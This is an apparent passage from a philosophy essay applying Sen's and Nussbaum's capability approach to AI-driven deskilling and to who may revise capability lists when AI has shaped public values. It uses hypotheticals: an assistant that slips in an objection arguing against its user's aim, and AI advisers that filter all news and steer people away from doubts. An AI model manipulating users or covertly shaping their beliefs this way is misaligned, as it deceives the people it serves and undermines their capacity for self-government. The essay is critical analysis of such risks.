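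We could test this by giving Nora an objection that actually argues for the new building, without telling her. If she notices and sends it back, the assistant is working for her much as the wheelchair works for the man. If she signs it, the objection isn't really hers. Noticing may be harder than it sounds. In a trial that Sánchez describes, wrong advice from an AI model misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy.

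It also matters whether Nora will still have the assistant next year. Like Agnes's chance to leave the convent, an assisted ability has to be secure in Wolff and de-Shalit's sense. According to Nussbaum, they worked with new immigrant groups in Britain and Israel and found that security was overwhelmingly important to people's ability to use and enjoy everything else on her list. She treats security as objective, so a government that bewitches people into feeling secure has not made them secure. Nora's trust in her provider therefore doesn't show that she can rely on it.

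A man who owns his wheelchair can keep it as long as he likes, and any competent mechanic can mend it. Nora's provider can raise the price, change what the assistant will argue, or close the service. She is less secure because of the terms of supply, not because she relies on software. The man would be insecure too if he hired his wheelchair by the week from a firm that could collect it at any time, and Nora would be fairly secure if she ran an AI model on her own computer. The law could improve her position by requiring providers to give notice before they withdraw or alter a service, and to let her take her records to a competitor.

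Even a perfectly secure assistant can't replace every ability, because sometimes the point is to do the thing oneself. Ferdman uses the example of Mount Everest, where the value of standing on the summit comes from having climbed it, so arriving by helicopter would lack that value. If Nora mainly wants to stop a car park, relying on an assistant will serve her well, but an assistant can't exercise practical reason for her. Ferdman contrasts people who form plans with people who follow the plans an assistant has made for them. Someone who let an assistant choose all her aims would not be forming a conception of the good, however well the aims suited her.

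*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026), a conference paper, goes further and claims that AI can't simulate moral cognition. That claim is disputable, but a capability theorist doesn't need it. Even if an assistant could reason about right and wrong better than any human expert, Nora would still be acting on its judgement rather than her own.

### Accept the loss, require practice, or keep a way back?

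The simplest answer is that Nora is an adult and the loss is her own business. If a man forgets his French because he stops using it, nobody has wronged him. Nussbaum leaves it to ordinary politics to deal with many choices that destroy a person's own capabilities.

But in choosing a free Saturday seven times, Nora never chose to lose the ability. The threshold also applies however someone came to fall below it, just as most of us think a hospital should treat a smoker's lungs. The answer is even worse for children who grow up with assistants, because they never had the ability in the first place. Ess, writing about virtues that people acquire by practice, uses "no-skilling" to mean the disappearance of the opportunities and surroundings in which people could have acquired a skill. Nussbaum thinks that destroying children's capabilities should be off-limits.

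A second answer is to require people to practise. Schools already do this, so making a class write without AI is nothing new in principle. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* proposes discouraging AI in some educational settings, partly because of a right to an open future. Hospitals can also require doctors to practise unaided, because patients might need them when the system fails. It is less clear how much practice would be enough. The Polish clinics already had regular days without AI, and the doctors found fewer adenomas on those days.

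Compelling Nora is much harder to justify, because she is an adult and the ability is mainly for her own use. A town that accepted only objections written without help would also probably receive very few.

For adults, it would be better to guarantee a real chance to regain the ability. Nora needs more than a library card, just as Agnes, the nun, needed more than an unlocked gate. Nora would need a class she could attend without losing pay, a teacher who still had the skill, and a council that worked at a pace people could keep up with. If the council allowed only two days for objections because assistants need only a minute, f1 would be unavailable even to residents who had never stopped reading plans.

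The Norwegian results slightly support the hope that skilled adults can recover lost skills. They don't cover people who never learned, so offering adults a way to regain a skill works only if schools have taught it to them first.

The guarantee has two other weaknesses. First, Nora has to notice that she needs it, and the Turkish students did not notice how little they had learned. The town could regularly offer her a free test and let her decide whether to take it. Second, the teaching may no longer be available if nobody uses it. After ten years without pupils, the teachers will have retired or forgotten the subject, so the state might have to pay a few people to keep up the skill.

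Politics needs more than a few people who can reason about it, because Nora's political capability is a share in the control citizens have together. If only five residents in a town of 10,000 can understand a building plan without help, the council has little to fear from them, and offering Nora a place in an evening class won't change that. So a capability theorist has good reason to agree with Ferdman here and encourage people to practise political reasoning, while leaving them free to refuse.

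### Which losses count?

Important technologies have often made skills obsolete. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* mentions archers displaced by gunpowder and scribes displaced by printing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, as Ferdman recalls, Socrates warns that writing will weaken people's memories. Critics expected calculators to destroy children's arithmetic, but Work Shift's *AI can't augment what it erodes* says research generally found that pupils with regular access to them used a wider range of problem-solving approaches. Rao, in *‘Deskilling’*, quotes a warning from *The Atlantic* to "resist the tug of sentimentality" about hard-won abilities.

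The objection is right about most skills, such as archery, which are not on Nussbaum's list of capabilities. Losing an ability counts only if it leaves someone below the threshold for a listed capability, even with any secure substitute taken into account.

| Ability | Does losing it count? |
|---|---|
| Long division | No, if calculators are cheap and reliable |
| Finding adenomas | Only if it puts patients' health at risk |
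| Reading | Yes |
| Judging reasons and planning one's life | Yes |
| Making and keeping friends | Yes |

The example of the endoscopists shows why it matters what replaces a lost skill. In one trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4 to 54.8 per cent. A patient might do better with a deskilled doctor and a working AI system than with a skilled doctor alone. The doctor's loss of skill would matter if the system were likely to fail or become too expensive. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* includes an argument about an electromagnetic pulse, which could disable many machines at once.

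Reading counts partly because Nussbaum names literacy in the fourth item of her list. Literacy also belongs there because a woman who can't read can have a machine read her a contract, but she can't check whether the reading is accurate.

Wolff and de-Shalit's other ideas help to decide which abilities to protect first. They call a functioning "fertile" if it promotes other capabilities, and a disadvantage "corrosive" if it damages them. Nussbaum complains that they don't make clear whether the functioning or the capability produces the benefit. With reading and reasoning, it is often the functioning, because people keep these abilities by using them. Someone who loses them will also find it harder to look after her health, defend her property or take part in politics.

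It is harder to judge whether losing the ability to write matters. An assistant can produce a letter much as a calculator produces a sum, and usually only the result matters. Nobody needs to preserve the skill of writing complaints to the gas company, for example. But many people find out what they think by trying to write it down, and if they stopped, their practical reason might suffer too. The study of advice-writing that Wharton describes is slight evidence for this. A school still has good reason to make a sixteen-year-old write her own essay about what she believes.

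## Who may set or revise the list when the public itself has changed?

Orvians fall below the threshold for political control only while political control is on the list. Suppose that in year 21, four in five vote in a referendum to remove it from their constitution. If they had the right to do this, the state no longer owes them a say in government, and Orvia's lowest score is no longer a matter of justice. If they didn't, somebody else must have the authority to decide what Orvians are owed, even though they are content.

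### Sen's case against a fixed list

Nussbaum could give the Orvians her own reasons for the list, but Sen thinks no theorist should settle the matter for them. He explains why in *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004) and at greater length in *Human Rights and Capabilities* (2005).

People draw up lists of capabilities for different purposes. When Mahbub ul Haq asked Sen in 1989 to help design what became the Human Development Index, they needed a very short list that existing statistics could cover. Someone specifying basic human rights needs a different list. If one list is meant for every purpose, a capability left off it gets no weight under any circumstances.

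Circumstances also change. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health, and not to worry much about whether everyone could communicate across the country. Sen thinks access to the internet has since become an important capability for all Indians.

People also learn. Feminist economists drew attention to freedoms that hardly anybody had recognised, such as freedom from a fixed, imposed family role. A list made final before their work would have left these out.

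Sen has made several capability lists himself, and he finds Nussbaum's extremely useful for stating minimal rights against deprivation. But he objects to "a grand mausoleum" for a final list that theorists have chosen without public discussion. Nussbaum doesn't want a final list either. Advicenow's *Capabilities as fundamental entitlements*, a summary of one of her papers, describes her list as open-ended and subject to ongoing revision, and she has already revised it on property. Sen, however, gives the public a much larger part in changing the list than she does.

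Public reasoning, as Sen means it, demands more than a vote. A claim about what matters has to survive open discussion among well-informed people. If a dictatorship forbids debate and few people there demand free speech, that is no evidence against free speech. The Orvian referendum has little authority by this test, because all the voters' news came through two AI systems that keep no record of what they leave out. Pellanders have independent newspapers, so if they held the same referendum, Sen could not dismiss the result so quickly.

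### Reasonable from where one stands

Two of Sen's ideas help to explain how a whole public can be wrong. The first comes from *Objectivity and Position* (1992). The moon looks small to anyone on Earth. Sen calls this positional objectivity, because the observation depends on where a person is but not on who she is. To find out how big the moon really is, we have to compare observations from different positions and work out what would explain them all. Sen calls the result trans-positional objectivity.

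A person can be reasonable and still lack relevant information. Suppose Ilse tosses a fair coin, sees that it is heads, and covers it with her hand. Her friend didn't see the coin, so he should put the chance of heads at one half, as should anyone else in his position. Ilse knows it is heads because she could see it from where she was sitting.

A person's position can include her education and customs. Sen reports that women in rural India expressed no strong sense of inequality in questionnaires, although they did worse than men in survival, literacy and nutrition. Some commentators concluded that there was no real inequality. Sen replies that the women's view was too widespread and systematic to be personal quirks, but that it was still distorted and helped sustain the inequality.

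He also warns against describing a position in too much detail. If we include a man's schooling, his upbringing and his wish to fit in, anyone in exactly that position would share his belief that women are inferior. But living in a society that reserves skilled work for men doesn't force anyone to believe this, because people who live there can and do disagree, and can criticise the belief from inside. Likewise, if even a few Orvians who get the same news as everyone else think they have lost control of their government, their neighbours could have noticed too. Noticing would be harder if each person's adviser had learned to steer her away from such doubts, because there might then be no dissenters to listen to.

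Positional objectivity is most useful when a belief can be checked against facts. An Orvian who believes that ministers drop unpopular plans can look at the record and find that they now seldom do. But suppose Ilse looks at the record and says she doesn't mind. She isn't wrong about the facts. If her position has distorted her values as well, we need a way to examine those values from outside that position.

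### The impartial spectator

Sen turns to Adam Smith, who thought we can judge our own feelings only by trying to see them as other people would. Smith's "impartial spectator" is an imagined onlooker who understands the situation but has no stake in it. Sen concludes that a country should expose even its domestic arrangements to views from "a certain distance". His examples are the stoning of adulterous women under the Taliban and the heavy use of the death penalty in parts of the United States. Rawls's social contract, by contrast, is an agreement among insiders.

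Some people will call criticism from abroad foreign interference. Sen answers that it often matches what dissenters at home are already saying. He thinks that describing imprisoned Iranian dissidents as ambassadors of Western values adds insult to injury. Looking at a distant society can also help critics see their own more clearly. Wells recalls that Smith compared Chinese foot-binding, which Europeans condemned, with the corsets that European custom made women wear.

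Wells applies the spectator to adaptive preferences, which Sen had not explicitly done. An observer who is surprised that a woman approves of her situation must first try to agree with her. He imagines himself in her place, looks for facts he has missed and, if he can, asks for her reasons. He may drop a prejudice of his own. If they still disagree, and only then, he should consider whether she has had a proper chance to think about her life. A Pellander who visited Ilse might arrive thinking that she must be lonely and discover that she isn't. He could still ask her what she would do if the government stopped giving her what she wants.

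People can also learn to be spectators of their own lives. Wells describes *Taru*, a soap opera that All India Radio broadcast in the state of Bihar in 2002 and 2003. In one story, a little girl demanded a birthday party like the ones her brothers had. Soon afterwards, there were reports from all over Bihar of birthday parties for girls and much open discussion about equality.

The case looks a little like Orvia's, because the broadcasters changed what people valued and the people seem to have approved. But listeners could compare the girl's party with the custom they knew, and argue about it with neighbours who disagreed, while Orvians have much less to compare their news with.

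Smith's method depends on where the spectator gets his standards. He starts from those of the society he grew up in and, as Wells notes, never gets entirely free of them. An Orvian who imagines an impartial onlooker will probably imagine another Orvian. Real foreigners would be more useful, but they may have grown up with the same two AI systems, in which case the only outside views left would be those in old books. Sen also concedes that a spectator's judgement lacks the moral force of an arrangement that everyone concerned has agreed to, so the visitor from Pelland isn't entitled to rewrite Orvia's constitution even if he is right about it.

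### Who proposes and who decides?

A public that wants to reason about its list still needs a method. Robeyns suggested one in 2003 for researchers who select capabilities. They should write the list down, defend it, and explain how they arrived at it. The list should be as general or as detailed as its use requires. They should draw up an ideal list before cutting it down to what they can measure or afford. The list should include everything important, without items that merely repeat one another.

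Much of this is meant to reduce bias. A researcher who starts from the available statistics, for instance, may never notice that they omit housework. Robeyns (2017), in *Critiques and Debates*, agrees with Sen that no single list could serve every purpose. She reads him as saying that when officials use capabilities to make a policy, the people affected should decide which capabilities count.

Robeyns has also warned that people who take part in such a decision may choose a list that reflects their own adaptation. Suppose Meena's village can choose three capabilities for the local council to spend money on. Sixty women come to the meeting, and 45 of them leave out reading because they have never had any use for it, so the council opens no reading class. Ten years later, a new generation of women who can't read leaves it out again. Drawing up an ideal list first might help, because somebody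 would have to explain why reading wasn't on it, but not if nobody at the meeting could think of a reason to include it.

Perhaps Robeyns and Nussbaum do not differ much in practice. According to course notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy, Politics, & Economics 160*, both propose lists to well-educated readers and revise them in response to criticism.

Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, defends philosophers who write such lists. He distinguishes the political objection, that philosophers have no right to choose for other citizens, from the epistemological objection, that they don't know enough to choose well. He replies to the political objection that a philosopher's list does not bypass democracy. One reason to agree is that citizens can reject it, like any other proposal. He also argues that Sen's side can't do without philosophy, because anyone who leaves the list to democracy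 needs a theory of democracy. In Orvia's case, they would need a theory that determines whether a referendum counts when two AI systems have selected all the news.

In *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities*, Byskov (2017) argues that philosophers who side with Claassen overestimate how much theory is needed to select capabilities. He would rather they look for ways to strengthen democratic processes.

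Claassen is right that proposing a list is different from imposing one. But Nussbaum wants her principles in constitutions, and a constitution binds even people who would now vote against it. If a court struck down the Orvian referendum because of her list, it would be imposing the list. So even if philosophers may write lists, we still need to know when a public may change one that is already in force.

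### Moral learning or ratification?

A parliament that adopted a capability list in 1800 would almost certainly have omitted a wife's right to refuse her husband sex. If nobody could ever revise the list, wives would still have no such claim. But if the public can revise it at will, Orvians can remove political control from it. The campaigners for wives' rights and the Orvians both believe they see more clearly than their grandparents did. Both might win 80 per cent of the vote, so we can't tell from the votes which of them has learned something.

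We can test three rules:

- **No revision.** The list stays as its first drafters wrote it.
- **Majority revision.** Most of the present public can change it.
- **Conditional revision.** Most of the present public can change it, but only while people are above the threshold for practical reason and political participation.

The conditional rule is a reconstruction that combines Sen's demand for open, informed discussion with Nussbaum's threshold. Neither of them states it. The table assumes that most voters want each change.

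| Proposed change | No revision | Majority revision | Conditional revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country where women vote and speak freely adds a wife's right to refuse sex | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| A country where women have no vote adds the same right | Blocked | Allowed | **Blocked** |
| Orvia removes political control | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Pelland removes living with other species | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
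| Pelland removes political control | Blocked | Allowed | **Allowed** |

The rule against revision protects the Orvians, but only because their list is older than their AI systems. If they had written it in year 20, the same rule would protect their new values from anyone who later doubted them. The rule gives the drafters lasting authority just because they came first.

Majority revision allows every change in the table, including Orvia's. It also has trouble with the country where women can't vote, because only men count toward the majority there. They happen to want the right thing in this example, but they could remove it next year without consulting any women.

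The conditional rule works well for Orvia, which is below the threshold for both capabilities, but the two results in bold are mistakes. Because women are too badly off to take part in the decision, the rule stops men from recognising a claim that women urgently need. We could fix this by applying the condition only to removals from the list. Additions are usually less dangerous, because people can decline an opportunity they don't want. But someone might try to add a husband's "right" to be obeyed, so any addition made below the threshold should be provisional until everyone can take part in reviewing it.

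Pelland has the opposite problem. Its people are above the threshold, so they may remove political control from the list. If the state then stops holding elections, they can't restore it, and neither can their children, who had no part in the choice. This is like the enforceable vow that Agnes wanted, except that it also binds people who never took it. A reasonable fix is that if a public removes either of the two capabilities that revision depends on, the removal lapses after, say, ten years unless people who are still above the threshold renew it. Pellanders who had given up their elections would no longer qualify to renew it, so their claim to political control would return.

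The condition should cover the thresholds as well as the items. Orvians could keep political control on the list but lower its threshold to their present score, which would remove their claim. Somebody also has to decide whether the condition holds, preferably from facts that a critic can check, such as whether Orvians can find out the reasons for the advice they get.

### Does the conditional rule smuggle in contested values?

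Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure can't avoid perfectionist assumptions, partly because he has to value deliberation before anyone deliberates. The conditional rule has the same feature because it gives practical reason and political participation a protection that the rest of the list lacks, and some people object to those two capabilities in particular.

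A village that has always followed its elders may want to take its list from them. Under the conditional rule, the villagers may remove items on the elders' advice only if they are able to question that advice and vote against it. A defender of the rule can point out that they need not do either. But the rule is still not neutral towards any villagers who believe, much as Agnes did about her vow, that respect for elders is worth less once disobedience is possible.

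The alternatives aren't neutral either. A ban on revision assumes the first drafters had authority over their descendants. Revision by majority vote assumes everyone's vote should count equally, which the elders may also deny. Any rule for changing the list has to specify whose judgement matters, and people disagree about that as well as about the list.

So the conditional rule does bring in contested values, though far fewer than Nussbaum's full list does, and its defender should admit this and argue for those values. The best argument is probably that a people has not revised its own list if its members could not think about the change or stop it. In that case, whoever chose their news or ran their advisers has revised it for them.

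This argument doesn't cover everyone whose values AI has changed. Pellanders who have come to prefer AI companions can remove affiliation from their list, as long as they can still reason and vote. Under this rule, someone who thinks this would be a terrible mistake can tell them so but can't overrule them.

### Three proposals from AI research

Researchers face a similar question about which values an AI system should follow. In 2024, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues proposed that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and are negotiated by the people the systems affect, rather than the preferences of individual users.

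Negotiation is a good way to protect people who already disagree. If a tenth of Orvians distrust the news, they can withhold their agreement until the two systems start recording what they leave out. But if the systems have influenced everybody in the same way, nobody will ask for those records. The participants could then agree on standards that are fair to all of them and still ratify the change. Sen prefers a spectator to a contract among insiders, and Orvians could apply this idea by inviting foreigners, or people who have lived without an adviser, to question the terms before anyone signs them.

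*Positive Alignment*, from May 2026, favours plural and local definitions of flourishing. Such variety could preserve some of the distance Smith wanted. If one Orvian valley never took up AI advisers, its people could describe what the rest of the country has lost. But a community that defines flourishing for itself can also choose a definition that leaves out what it has lost, and its neighbours may feel they have no right to object. The definitions may also differ only superficially if every community wrote its own with help from the same AI model.

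A measure of diversity can also mislead. Sahoo scores the diversity of AI-made culture by dividing it by the diversity of the human culture around it, with the score capped at 1. If AI-made culture measures 2 on some scale and human culture measures 4, the score is 0.5. If human culture then becomes more uniform and falls to 2, the score rises to 1, although AI-made culture is no more diverse than before. Sahoo notices this danger and would have his citizen assemblies recalibrate the measure.

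Those assemblies are the most direct attempt to address influence, because they decide before people start using a system. A lottery picks the members, with guaranteed places for minority cultures, and independent advisers help them. No company may release a new class of cultural AI, such as companions, until an assembly has set rules for it, and officials can't override those rules at their own discretion.

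The members can't have been influenced by a system that nobody has used, but they will have used older ones, and Sahoo himself believes that social media had already changed people's politics. The assemblies also work in 18-month cycles. Orvia would go through about thirteen of these in twenty years, and many members of the later assemblies would have grown up with systems that earlier assemblies approved.

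Slow change could also get past some of his safeguards. Suppose regulators must hold a review when a score for human influence falls by more than 5 percentage points in a year. A score that falls by 4 points every year would drop from 90 to 10 in twenty years without triggering that review. Assemblies would also reconsider their rules when a score crossed a warning level, but an assembly that had got used to low scores could lower the level.

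One remedy would be to require each assembly to respond to the reasons the first one gave, as a court explains why it is departing from an old judgment. The members might read those reasons carefully and still reject them. Sahoo accepts that a community may legitimately choose to give AI more influence over its culture. He would respect that choice while keeping the institutions that allow the community to change course later, and he admits that this is a tension "without clean resolution". A time limit like the one for Pelland would at least make each generation choose again.
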